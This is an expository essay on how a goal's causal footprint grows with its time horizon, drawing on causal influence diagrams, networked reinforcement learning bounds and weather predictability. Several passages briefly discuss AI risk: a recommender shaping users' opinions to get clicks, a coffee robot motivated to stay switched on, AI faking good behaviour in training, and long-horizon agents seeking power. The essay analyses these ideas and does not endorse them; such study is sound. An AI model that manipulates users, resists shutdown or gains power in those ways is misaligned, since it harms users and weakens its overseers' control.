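# How the causal footprint of a goal widens with its time horizon

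## The argument and its terms

The causal footprint of a goal is the set of things in the world on which the goal's outcome causally depends. If the goal is a pot of tea in five minutes, the footprint is little more than the kettle, the water and the electricity supply. If the goal is to run a profitable tea house in ten years, the footprint includes rents, rival tea houses, the tea harvest, fashion and the tax on sugar. One argument generalises from such pairs, claiming that the longer the *evaluation horizon* (the time between acting and the moment at which someone judges the outcome), the wider the footprint and the harder it becomes to pursue the goal without getting involved in everything.

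Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Causes spread. A change in one thing alters the things next to it, those alter others in turn, and each of these steps takes time.
2. An outcome further off in time therefore has more causes.
3. A goal whose outcome has more causes gives its pursuer more to attend to, and more that it would pay to influence.
4. So a goal with a distant outcome leads its pursuer out of the domain it started in, and only goals with a short horizon stay inside one.

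A domain here means the range of things that whoever set the goal expected the pursuer to deal with, such as the board for a chess program or the ledgers for a bookkeeper.

Ambiguity in two terms makes this argument weaker than it sounds. "Cause" means something weaker in the early steps than in the later ones, and people use "horizon" for at least three different lengths of time.

### One petrol station

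The tea example is slightly unfair, because a tea house is a more ambitious goal than a pot of tea as well as a later one. A fairer comparison keeps the goal fixed and changes only the date. For example, the owner of a petrol station might care about its profit tomorrow, a year from now or fifteen years from now.

| Profit | What bears on it | What the owner might do |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | The price on the sign, the price across the road, fuel in the tanks, weather, roadworks, a working card reader | Change the price, call in a delivery, mend the reader |
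| In a year | Wholesale cost and behind it the price of crude oil, the supply contract, customers' habits, fuel tax, a new rival on the ring road | Renegotiate the contract, fix fuel costs in advance, improve the shop, object to the rival's planning application |
| In fifteen years | How many drivers have electric cars, battery prices, laws on selling new petrol cars, the route of a bypass, the state of the underground tanks, the value of the land | Install chargers, buy the rival, lobby the council, sell up |

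The list does get longer and more political, but some things also drop off it. The roadworks and the card reader matter a good deal to profit tomorrow but have no measurable effect on profit in fifteen years.

The rival across the road matters from the first day, but a fifteen-year horizon gives the owner more useful things to do about the rival. A buyout, for example, could never pay for itself in a day's extra profit, but it might over fifteen years. Here the longer horizon makes more actions worthwhile without making more things relevant, and these two effects are easy to confuse.

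### Drawing the footprint

A causal graph makes the idea exact. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses *causal influence diagrams*, which have a node for each variable, a special node for the decision and another for utility (whatever the decision-maker tries to maximise), and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. The arrows may never form a loop, but a petrol station owner's price affects the rival's price, which affects the owner's next price. Drawing every variable once per time step avoids the loop, because each arrow then runs from one step to the next.

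Here is a toy version in which a step is a week. Profit depends on three things from the week before: the station's price, the rival's price and the wholesale cost of fuel. The rival's price depends on the station's price and the wholesale cost. Wholesale cost depends on the price of crude oil, and the price of crude depends on how much the oil producers pump. Write F(h) for the footprint at a horizon of h weeks, meaning every variable from which a path of at most h arrows leads to profit. Then:

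- F(1) = station's price, rival's price, wholesale cost
- F(2) = the same, plus the price of crude
- F(3) = the same, plus the producers' output
- F(4) = F(3)

The footprint stops growing at three weeks only because the diagram has no more variables. In a real network, how fast it grows depends on how the arrows connect the variables.

A path of at most two arrows is also a path of at most three, so F(h+1) always contains F(h). In this sense the footprint cannot shrink as the horizon grows, and the claim that later outcomes have at least as many causes is true by construction. Because the claim holds whatever the facts about petrol stations, it gives the owner no reason to do anything in particular.

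The diagram also assumes that the same arrows hold in every step. This is harmless over four weeks, but over fifteen years the arrows change, as electric cars cut the link between crude oil and driving. Everitt and colleagues concede that such changing relationships are hard to express in causal diagrams.

### Possible, material and usable dependence

The graph captures *possible dependence*, meaning that some chain of causes runs from the thing to the outcome within the time allowed, however weak its effect. Everitt and colleagues' theorems are also about possibility. For example, they prove that a diagram "admits" an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path runs from the decision through that variable to utility. "Admits" means that at least one set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce the incentive, though others might not. Everitt and colleagues also point out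 that such results do not show how strong one incentive is relative to another.

An outcome *depends materially* on a thing if changing the thing would change the outcome by more than a stated tolerance. Suppose that each arrow in the toy graph passes on half of any change that reaches it. The producers' output is three arrows from profit, so a change in output reaches profit at an eighth of its original size. With a tolerance of a fifth, output belongs to the footprint but has no material effect. If each arrow doubled the change instead, it would reach profit at eight times its original size, and would outweigh an equal change in any variable nearer to profit. F(3) is the same in both cases because the arrows are the same.

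Routes can also have opposing effects. A rise in wholesale cost reduces the owner's margin, but it also raises the rival's price, which brings some drivers back to the owner. If each arrow has a strength of one half, the route through the rival's price offsets half of the loss from the direct route.

The tolerance comes from the goal, and goals with the same date can differ a lot in how much they tolerate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, contrasts two outcomes a year off: that the drinking water is not poisoned, and that a company has made a billion dollars. A great many different futures satisfy the first and rather few satisfy the second. On the definitions here, the company's goal has far more material causes than the water's, at an identical horizon. (Readers of Everitt and colleagues should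 know that "materiality" has another meaning there. It concerns information: an observation is material if losing sight of it would lower the best result that the decision-maker could achieve.)

*Usable dependence* is narrower again. The pursuer of the goal must be able to foresee the effect well enough to gain by acting on the thing. This depends partly on whether the pursuer can affect the thing at all. In Everitt and colleagues' formal work, controlling a variable has value if the decision-maker would do better by being able to set it at will, while an *instrumental control incentive* also requires that the decision can affect the variable.

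Their example is a system that recommends posts to get clicks. The opinions a user held beforehand affect the clicks, so controlling them would be useful, but no choice of posts can change the past. The posts do affect the opinions the user forms after reading them, and those opinions affect the clicks, so a system that maximises clicks may gain by shaping them. Similarly, the petrol station can influence its rival's price but not the oil producers' output.

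The other part is foresight, which the formal work assumes, because its optimal decision-maker knows the whole model. Suppose a chance conversation between two councillors settles the route of a bypass, and the route determines the station's fate. Profit in fifteen years then depends materially on that conversation, but the owner could not act on this, because there is no way to know which conversation it would be or how a nudge would change it.

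The steps of the argument rely on different senses of "cause". If "cause" means possible dependence, it is safe to say that causes spread and that later outcomes have more of them. A longer horizon gives the pursuer more to *attend to* only if the added causes are material and knowing about them helps. For example, the owner cannot move the price of crude but can gain from a forecast of it by fixing fuel costs in advance. A longer horizon gives the pursuer more to *influence* only if the added causes are usable. The spread of causes in the sense of possible dependence therefore doesn't show that a long-horizon agent will meddle everywhere, because that conclusion is about usable causes.

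The word "only" makes the last step depend on an even stronger assumption, that every long goal has a wide usable footprint and that nothing except a shorter horizon can narrow it. The recommender is a difficult case for this assumption. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the system's reward, which removes the incentive to shape them without shortening the horizon.

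A goal with a short time horizon can also have a wide causal footprint. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, imagines asking a very capable system to paint all the cars on Earth pink and do nothing else. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) One failure Yudkowsky wants to rule out is the system painting everything pink to be sure of covering anything that might count as a car. A tight deadline doesn't specifically prevent this, so Yudkowsky describes a task as limited in space and effort as well as time.

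Even if only short-term goals stay inside a domain, it does not follow that a short-term goal will stay inside one. Confining a system by giving it a deadline would require the second claim to be true.

### Three lengths of time

So far "horizon" has meant the evaluation horizon. Discussions of AI agents (systems that take actions with tools as well as answering questions) use similar words for two other quantities. *Run length* is how long an agent works, in clock time, without a person stepping in. *Task length* is the time a skilled person would need for the task, used as a measure of the task's difficulty.

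Run length, task length and evaluation horizon can all differ at once. Suppose a forestry service asks an agent which trees to plant on a burnt hillside. The agent reads the soil surveys and climate projections and settles on a mixture of species in ten minutes, which is the run length. A skilled forester would have needed three days for the same work, which is the task length. The evaluation horizon is fifty years, because whether the mixture was a good one depends on the forest that stands there then. The run length can also be the longest of the three. An agent that sorts incoming post for a month without supervision has a run length of a month, though a person could sort each letter in a few seconds and anyone can check the result the same day.

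The best-known measurements come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR uses "time horizon" to mean the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In the FAQ to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR states that this is not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 2026 note for METR, by one of the main contributors to the original work, repeats the point and describes the figure as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

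Run length, the time an agent works between starting and stopping, looks quite different. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found a median of about 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes in records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of the same period, was nearly five hours in late 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities of public models in AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Neither number indicates when the work will have its effects. For example, a bug fix that takes an agent 45 seconds may stay in a bank's software for twenty years.

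Two parties to the same piece of work may also have different evaluation horizons, because each horizon belongs to a particular goal. Carlsmith describes a person who wants to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year and asks an AI for plans. The AI cares only about the immediate reward for each suggestion. If the person can recognise a good next step but not invent one, the AI's best way to earn that reward is to offer steps that really do lead to the money. The person's horizon is more than a year and the AI's is a few minutes, although the plans cover the same period for both. Similarly, the forestry agent has a fifty-year goal only if it cares about the forest. If it cares instead about the approval of whoever reads the planting plan, its horizon ends when that person judges the plan that afternoon.

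### Why the question comes up in debates over AI

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) is an early paper that discusses long horizons and wide scope together. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann worry most about broadly-scoped goals, which apply to "long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks, or unprecedented situations". Length of time and breadth of scale appear in this list as separate ways for a goal to be broad. They are also separate in the paper's example, in which people evolved to seek the approval of those around them, and some now seek it across the world (physical scope) or across generations (time). The definition doesn't imply that one produces the other. The argument about causal footprints would supply that link by making breadth in space a consequence of length in time.

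The link between a goal's time horizon and its causal footprint would matter because some writers, including Barak and Edelman in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, hope to get the benefits of powerful AI from systems with short-term goals. Ngo and colleagues' example of a robot that fetches coffee gives some support to this hope. The robot has a motive to stay switched on, since it cannot fetch coffee otherwise, but only until the errand is done.

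Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), also finds the idea promising, but for reasons that have little to do with the number of causes. Long horizons give an agent more time to gain and use power, and they make it worthwhile to give something up now for an advantage later, such as by behaving well in order to be trusted with more. Similarly, the petrol station owner's rival was always in the footprint, but buying out the rival pays for itself only over the longer horizon. These reasons could hold even if footprints did not widen at all.

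Carlsmith cautions that how short a horizon must be to be safe depends on how much the agent can do in that time, so a limit that is short enough for one system may be far too long for a more capable one. This caution applies to both lines of reasoning.

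## How far dependence spreads through a network over time

The petrol station's footprint stopped growing after three weeks because its diagram ran out of variables. We can see how a footprint grows when variables don't run out by imagining a large network of parts whose states can change, such as roads with queues of cars or people who are ill or well. Time passes in *rounds*. In each round, every part takes a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current states of that part and its neighbours.

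In such a network, a change can cross at most one link per round. The state of a part after k rounds can therefore depend only on the starting states of parts within k links of it.

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) applies a model of this kind to traffic signals, where the queue on a road depends on the roads that feed it; to epidemics, where a person's risk depends on which contacts are ill; and to wireless networks, where users who share an access point block each other's messages. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar model for heating a building zone by zone.

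### Line, grid and tree

How many parts lie within k links depends on the shape of the network.

| Shape | Parts within k links | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line | 2k + 1 | 21 | 41 |
| A square grid, four neighbours each | 2k² + 2k + 1 | 221 | 841 |
| A tree in which every part has three links | 3 × 2^k − 2 | 3,070 | 3,145,726 |

Doubling the time roughly doubles the footprint on the line, quadruples it on the grid, and multiplies it by about a thousand on the tree. After 32 rounds, the footprint on the tree would include more parts than there are people on Earth. Dependence spreads more slowly through real social networks, because many of a person's friends' friends are already their friends.

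These counts are upper limits even on possible dependence, since a nearby part may have features that never affect the outcome. Liang, Shi and colleagues (*Causality Meets Locality*, 2025) find the relevant features by tracing arrows backwards from one agent's reward, just as F(h) was traced from the petrol station's profit. Their program, however, has to learn the arrows from data. On a road network, for example, this could exclude the cars on the next road that are waiting to turn the other way.

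### What a discount factor does to distant causes

How much the distant parts of the network matter depends on how heavily the goal weighs later outcomes. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards, designers usually multiply a reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each round of delay. A reward ten rounds away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now if γ = 0.9, and about nine tenths as much if γ = 0.99. A γ closer to 1 therefore acts like a longer horizon, though one that tapers off instead of ending on a set date.

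In the model of Qu and colleagues, each part of the network is an agent that chooses its action by looking at its own state, and in every round it earns a reward between zero and some maximum r̄. The most that one agent can earn in total is r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + …, which comes to r̄/(1−γ). Call this c. Now change the starting states and actions of every part more than κ links away, in any way and all at once. The agent's expected total changes by no more than c·γ^(κ+1). Qu and colleagues call this the *exponential decay property*, and the proof is short:

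1. Run the network twice. The two runs start identically within κ links of the agent and differ in any way at all beyond that.
2. Up to and including round κ, no difference has had time to arrive, so the agent's expected rewards are the same in both runs.
3. From round κ+1 onwards, assume the worst, which is that the agent earns r̄ in every round of one run and nothing in the other. After discounting, the gap adds up to r̄γ^(κ+1) + r̄γ^(κ+2) + …, which is c·γ^(κ+1).

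The proof does not assume that effects weaken as they travel. For example, suppose that in a line of messengers, each one copies in every round the message that the one before it was holding, and the last messenger earns r̄ whenever it holds a yes. If someone changes a message 50 places back, the change arrives intact 50 rounds later. It matters less only because round 50 has less weight in the goal. If the line is endless and every message more than κ places back changes from no to yes, the last messenger's total rises by exactly c·γ^(κ+1), so the bound can't be tightened without further assumptions about the network.

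Suppose the tolerance is 1% of c, which is to say 1% of the most that the agent could ever earn. The radius beyond which nothing is material is then the first κ for which γ^(κ+1) falls below 0.01. This is 43 links for γ = 0.9 and 458 links for γ = 0.99. On a grid, 43 links take in 3,785 parts and 458 links take in 420,445. On the tree, 43 links already take in about 26 trillion parts, so any real network of that shape would lie entirely within the radius. (The radius counts rounds and not hours, so it also covers less clock time when rounds are short.)

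A longer horizon widens the region that might matter materially, and the radius grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. This bound is a worst case, though, and real effects can be far smaller. In one experiment, Qu and colleagues put eight agents in a line with γ = 0.7 and rewarded only the first, whenever the second had been "on" in the previous round. If an agent in between tries to be on, it succeeds for certain when the next agent along is on and with probability 0.8 when that agent is off. The next agent's state therefore changes the probability of success by only 0.2. A change at the far end passes through six such links, so it shifts the first agent's probability of reward in one round by 0.2⁶, or 0.000064. The general bound allows an effect of 8% of c from the same place, which is tens of thousands of times larger.

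### Networks that forget

The second result of Qu and colleagues replaces the worst case in the third step with a bound that shrinks over time. It relies on *mixing*, in which the influence of a system's starting state fades and the system approaches a stable distribution of states. Suppose that, from any start, the distribution of each agent's state and action after t rounds is within c′μ^t of its long-run distribution, where μ is between 0 and 1 and a smaller μ means faster mixing. Both runs are then within c′μ^t of the same long-run distribution, so they are within 2c′μ^t of each other. The gap in expected reward at round t is therefore at most 2c′μ^t·r̄, whereas the first proof allowed a gap as large as r̄.

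Discounting and forgetting now multiply. The bound becomes 2c′r̄/(1−γμ) times (γμ)^(κ+1), so the decay rate per link is γμ in place of γ. With μ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 the rate is 0.891, and the radius for a 1% tolerance drops from 458 links to 39. As γ approaches 1, the radius rises only to 43 links, whereas without forgetting it would grow without limit. A goal with a very long horizon can therefore have a modest material footprint, provided that the network forgets quickly enough. (The 1% here is a share of the new constant. If c′ is 1, the new constant is about 18r̄, where c was 100r̄. Keeping the tolerance at 1% of the old c would bring the radius down to 25 links.)

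However, the constant c′ can be large enough to make the bound useless. Suppose a hundred messengers stand in a line. In each round the first tosses a coin to choose between yes and no, and the others pass messages along. After a hundred rounds the line holds only coin tosses, so the system has mixed completely. But for the first 99 rounds the starting messages still determine what the last messenger holds, and a forgetting rate of μ = 0.9 fits this line only if c′ is about 17,000. The bound on the effect of parts more than 50 links away is then larger than any reward the last messenger could get, so it rules nothing out. Whether the bound is useful therefore depends on how soon a system starts to forget, as well as on whether it eventually does.

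### Goals without a discount

Some goals do not discount future rewards. The operator of a communication network, for example, cares about throughput over the long run, and hence about the long-run average reward per round. In a system that mixes, a single change today cannot alter that average, but it can alter the total amount by which rewards exceed or fall short of the average before the system settles.

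The first bound fails for this total, because the last messenger gains a full r̄ from a changed message whether the change began five places back or five thousand. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition under which effects still fade with distance. For each part, the condition sums how far a change in each neighbour's current state can shift the probabilities of the part's next state, on a scale from 0 (no influence) to 1 (the neighbour settles it), and adds the same measure for the part's own state and action. If the sum is no more than some ρ below 1 for every part, a disturbance shrinks to at most ρ times its size each round, and changes beyond κ links alter the total by at most r̄/(1−ρ) times ρ^(κ+1). If the goal is also discounted, the rate becomes γρ.

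This condition is strict. On a grid, where each part depends on its four neighbours and its own past, the five influences must average less than 0.2. The messengers don't meet the condition because each one's predecessor has an influence of exactly 1.

Qu and colleagues also generated random networks, with ten agents in a line or twelve in a small grid, and computed how much the agents beyond each distance affected the agent at the end of the line or in the corner of the grid. The effect fell exponentially with distance. This suggests that influence commonly fades with distance in networks with random probabilities, but it is weak evidence about roads, power lines or supply chains, because people build those to carry things from one end to the other.

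*A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) loosens the condition. In its two-agent example, agent 1 has an influence of 0.6 on its own next state and 0.6 on agent 2's, while agent 2 has an influence of 0.6 on itself and none on agent 1. The influences on agent 2 add up to 1.2, so the earlier test fails. But because agent 2 never affects agent 1, influence can't build up by passing back and forth between them, and disturbances eventually shrink to about 0.6 of their size each round. The new condition depends only on this long-run rate (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the table of influences), so it can hold even when the influences on one part add up to more than 1. It covers more networks but, as the messengers show, still puts little limit on how far a change spreads in the early rounds. Once the first messenger tosses coins, the line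 has no loops and a long-run rate of zero, yet a change still crosses all of it undiminished.

### Agents that see further and react more sharply

So far each agent has acted on its own state alone. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) models agents that may also observe parts of the network up to m links away. A change m links from an agent's neighbour can then immediately affect the neighbour's action, which affects the agent's own next state. Influence can therefore cross m+1 links in a single round, and the guaranteed decay per link slows from a factor of γ to γ^(1/(m+1)). For γ = 0.9 and agents that see four links away, the radius for a 1% tolerance grows from 43 links to roughly 220. If every agent can see the whole network, a change anywhere can affect any other part within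 one round.

How far dependence spreads also depends on how strongly agents react. Chakraborty and colleagues split the influence of one part on another into a direct route through the environment and a route through an agent's reaction. In one of their examples, agent 2's next state simply copies agent 1's last action. A test that ignores behaviour has to treat agent 2 as completely dependent on agent 1. But if agent 1 hardly varies its action when its own state changes, its state hardly affects agent 2. If agent 1 reacts sharply, the dependence is complete again. Reactions can also create links missing from the original network. For example, when a wholesaler watches a harbour and supplies a village, the harbour affects the village even if no road joins them.

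Randomness in the agents' choices weakens this second route. Chakraborty and colleagues consider agents that choose better-looking actions with higher probability, where a "temperature" sets how evenly they spread their choices. Raising the temperature makes it easier to guarantee that effects stay local but takes the agents further from the best policy, so the guarantee is weakest for the agents that optimise hardest. All these results assume that each agent keeps the same policy throughout. An agent that revises its policy when conditions change adds another route for dependence to spread.

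### Whether a small footprint is easy to act on

If distant parts have little effect on an agent's total, the agent can ignore them and still estimate that total well. Qu and colleagues prove this with the same error bound, c·γ^(κ+1), and build their learning method on it. But the method has to learn a value for every combination of states and actions within κ links. For a grid with κ = 10 and only two states and two actions per part, that is 4²²¹ combinations, a number with 134 digits. In the experiment with eight agents in a line, performance improved as κ rose, but only a little beyond κ = 1 and not measurably beyond κ = 4. Qu and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to the growing difficulty of training and partly to noise. So a part can be in the footprint, and even matter slightly, without being useful to a learner with limited data.

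Looking further through the network can even make the estimate worse. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error for learners with a fixed number of adjustable parameters. The error from ignoring everything beyond k links shrinks exponentially as k grows, but the error from compressing everything within k links into the same few parameters may grow. The best k for such a learner can therefore be smaller than the distance at which other agents still have an effect.

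The decay results concern how well a given set of policies does, but the best policies may depend on much more. Qu and colleagues show this with a puzzle in which every agent picks a colour each round and is rewarded when its colour differs from those of all its neighbours. Finding policies that earn the highest possible average reward amounts to finding out whether the network can be coloured without a clash, which is a hard problem (NP-hard) for three or more colours. Strictly speaking, effects do fade in this puzzle, although Qu and colleagues take its difficulty as a reason not to expect fading in general. Once the agents have fixed their policies, an agent's reward depends only on its neighbours' recent colours, and the starting colours stop mattering after a few rounds. But choosing a good policy involves the whole network, because the right colour for one agent depends on what its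 neighbours choose, which depends on what their neighbours choose, and so on.

Zhang and colleagues give an example where distance plays no part. Two agents each choose a or b, and they share a reward of 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and 0 if they differ. If each starts out choosing a less than a third of the time, each does better by choosing b more often, and both settle on b, for a reward of 1 instead of 2. Knowing the whole footprint doesn't help either agent here, because neither can gain by changing its choice alone.

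### Things that everyone depends on

The neighbour assumption fails for something like an interest rate, which affects every firm and responds to all of them. If the rate is added to the network as another part, every pair of firms is at most two links apart. The theorem still holds, but it is useless because a radius of two links covers the whole economy. Qu and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for dense networks, in which most parts have links to most others. Occasional long links are less of a problem. Qu and colleagues describe an extension in which links appear at random in each round and long ones are exponentially rarer than short ones. A weaker form of decay still holds there. They leave open what happens when links can change arbitrarily.

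The assumption that rewards have a fixed maximum also matters for long-term goals, because wealth and market share can compound. If the maximum reward grows by 5% per round, a discount factor of 0.9 behaves like 0.945, and the radius for a 1% tolerance goes from 43 links to 81. If the maximum grows faster than discounting shrinks it, this bound no longer applies.

An interest rate can be material to a firm even though almost no single distant firm is, because ten thousand firms together move the rate a lot while each one barely moves it. The exponential decay property limits the combined effect of everything beyond κ links, so it doesn't distinguish many small effects from a few large ones. When the effects are many and small, it may be enough to follow one number that sums up the other firms.

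Herbert Simon and Albert Ando proved in 1961 that some systems allow this kind of summary. They studied linear systems made up of groups, with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. In the short run, each group moves towards its own internal balance almost as if the others didn't exist. In the long run the groups do affect each other, but by then the parts of each group move together, so one total or average per group is enough to describe how. They used the example of a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into offices by thin partitions. Suppose that temperature differences between offices in the same room shrink by half each hour, while differences between rooms shrink by a hundredth. After a day, the differences between offices in a room are less than a millionth of their original size, while those between rooms are still almost four fifths of theirs.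 To forecast one office's temperature an hour ahead, you need to know the temperatures of the offices beside it. To forecast it a week ahead, you have to take the other rooms into account, but you need only the average temperature of each room.

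## Chaotic systems: what weather forecasts depend on

In Simon and Ando's building, the warmth of one office soon matters only as part of the average for its room. In the atmosphere, small differences often grow instead. Moving air carries heat and moisture, which set other air moving, so two nearly identical states of the atmosphere can diverge until they no longer resemble each other. Weather is a good case for studying how this affects a causal footprint, because forecasters make predictions every day and find out within a week or two how wrong they were.

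### Why small differences grow

The argument that they must grow goes back to Edward Lorenz's *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963). Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considered systems that follow exact rules with no randomness, and in which friction and other losses keep the state within bounds. Somewhat simplified, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Because the state stays within bounds, it will eventually come very close to a state it has been in before.
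2. Suppose that small differences never grow. Then whatever follows the second occasion will stay close to whatever followed the first.
3. The system will therefore go on repeating itself, more or less, for ever.

Apart from its daily and yearly cycles, the atmosphere doesn't repeat itself, so small differences in it must grow. This argument would fail if the atmosphere were stable now but gradually becoming less so. Lorenz thought this improbable, since it would mean that long-range forecasting is getting harder and we ought to master it soon. His paper also works through an example, three equations simplified from a model of a fluid heated from below. Every solution he computed was unstable, although the equations contain no randomness.

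None of this gives a timescale, as Lorenz (1975, 1982) acknowledged. To get one, researchers run a computer model of the atmosphere twice from slightly different starting states and watch the two runs diverge. Lorenz's *The Butterfly Effect* (2012), a reprint of a 1972 talk, describes the method. One run represents the real weather, and the other represents a forecast made with a perfect model but imperfect observations.

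### How long a forecast lasts

Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every D days. Let e be the error in the starting state and E the largest error at which the forecast is still useful. The forecast then lasts for

T = D × log₂(E ÷ e)

days, because log₂(E ÷ e) is the number of doublings between e and E. Two weeks is often given as the limit for weather forecasts. As *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* recounts, that figure is tied to a doubling time of five days, which Jule Charney and colleagues found in 1966 with an early computer model of the global atmosphere. With D = 5, a range of 14 days means that E is about seven times e.

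Because errors double every five days, halving the initial error extends the forecast range by five days, however long the range already is. To extend it from two weeks to two months, forecasters would need a starting state nearly 600 times more accurate.

The doubling time depends on the type of error and on the model. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) reports that Lorenz, in his talk, gave about three days for errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems. In some recent machine-learning models, errors double in about a day. The table shows how much a better starting state would help in each case.

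| Initial error cut to | Days gained if errors double in 5 days | In 3 days | In 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| A tenth | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| A thousandth | 50 | 30 | 10 |

In the networks of the previous section, discounting and mixing reduced the influence of distant causes over time. In weather forecasting, the effects of small errors instead grow with the horizon. A slight misreading of the humidity over the Azores has no noticeable effect on tomorrow's forecast, but it substantially changes the forecast for Paris ten days ahead.

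### A limit that better data can't move

The formula allows a forecast of any length if e is small enough. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some systems can be forecast only up to a fixed time. Within that time, two states of such a system that start almost identical become as different as two states picked at random, and shrinking the initial difference does not extend the time. With the constants Lorenz chose, individual clouds were predictable for about an hour, weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

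This is because errors in small things double faster. A cyclone contains clouds, and the clouds contain eddies. An error in an eddy soon spoils the forecast of its cloud, and errors in clouds spoil the forecast of the cyclone. The physicist Tim Palmer illustrates the limit with a model that assumes the air is uniform inside each box of a grid and gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes adds smaller motions to the model. If errors in these grow twice as fast, the forecast improves by 3.5 days. A second halving adds 1.75 days and a third adds 0.875, for a total of 13.1 days. Infinitely many halvings would give 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days.

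Palmer calls this "the real butterfly effect" and distinguishes it from the milder chaos of Lorenz's three equations, in which a smaller error always allows a longer forecast. When Palmer wrote, no one had proved whether the equations of fluid motion have a finite prediction limit.

As the horizon lengthens, the footprint of a forecast may expand to include smaller features of the atmosphere as well as more distant ones. However, those small features may not be what limits forecasts today. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined detailed simulations of two winter storms, each run many times from slightly different starting states. The differences between starting states were largest at the longest wavelengths, which suggests that regional forecasts often go wrong because of modest errors in the broad pattern, before errors in the eddies have had time to spread to larger scales.

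### Forecasting one region

The footprint's geographic spread is clearest in regional models, which cover one part of the world in fine detail. Weather keeps arriving from outside the region, so the model needs values for the air at its edges throughout the run. Those values usually come from a coarser model of a larger area.

The model's edges matter more the longer the forecast runs, according to *Lateral Boundary Conditions*, lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The notes advise keeping the area of interest as far from the edges as possible. They describe a study in which Treadon and Petersen (1993) ran forecasts for the same area with the model's edges at different distances, and the error rose as the edges came closer.

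Influence from the edges can also travel inwards faster than the wind. Vukicevic and Errico (1990) ran two simulations of Europe and northern Africa that differed only in the values supplied at the edges. Six hours later, the height of a pressure level in the middle of the atmosphere differed by more than 5 metres across much of the map. The difference was small, since a passing weather system can move that level by a hundred metres or more, but it had reached places too distant for the wind to have carried it there. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee notes offer two explanations. One is that mismatches at the edges set off waves that cross the region quickly. The other is an artefact of the calculation, in which the value at each grid point depends on its neighbours' values at every step, as in the networks described earlier. On a 15 km grid with a step of 90 seconds, a tiny numerical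 change could cross 600 km in an hour, whatever the wind speed.

Adamov, Oskarsson and colleagues (2025), in *Building Machine Learning Limited Area Models*, tested how much outside information a regional model needs. They trained models for a region around Denmark and another around Switzerland on past weather, and gave them data from a surrounding strip 0, 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,600 km wide. With no strip, the Swiss model clearly diverged from the real weather after a few hours. With any of the four strips, it did about equally well for all 48 hours tested. The Danish results were similar.

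A strip of 400 km was enough only because the models received fresh data for it throughout the run, so weather approaching from the Atlantic appeared in the strip before it reached Switzerland. Without those updates, longer forecasts would have needed data from further away. Adamov and colleagues put the speed of the fastest weather features in the Danish region at 750 km in three hours. At that speed, weather could arrive from 12,000 km away within 48 hours, and from the far side of the world in a little over three days. Real weather seldom moves so fast or so straight for that long, so these distances are on the high side.

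The strip therefore stands in for the rest of the world, and its data have to come from a separate forecast. In the tests of width, the data were unusually good because they came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. The models received a record of what actually happened at their edges, including up to six hours ahead of the moment they had reached. Removing this future data made the forecasts significantly worse. In a related experiment with the Swiss model, Adamov and colleagues replaced ERA5 with forecasts from a global model, which is what a working forecaster would have, and errors rose.

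A petrol station owner who gets a weekly forecast of the wholesale price does the same thing, with the forecast standing in for the oil producers. How far ahead this works depends on how good the forecasts are, and weather forecasts have their own limit.

### A month of skill, with hindsight

Some recent work suggests that this limit may be longer than two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on records from 1979 to 2015. For each of 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, they searched for the starting state that would have given the best forecast.

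The search works backwards from the outcome. Vonich and Hakim compare GraphCast's forecast with the actual weather. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they can calculate how each number in the starting state contributed to the error. They adjust the starting state slightly, rerun the forecast, and repeat the process many times. The first window is two days long, and they extend it three days at a time.

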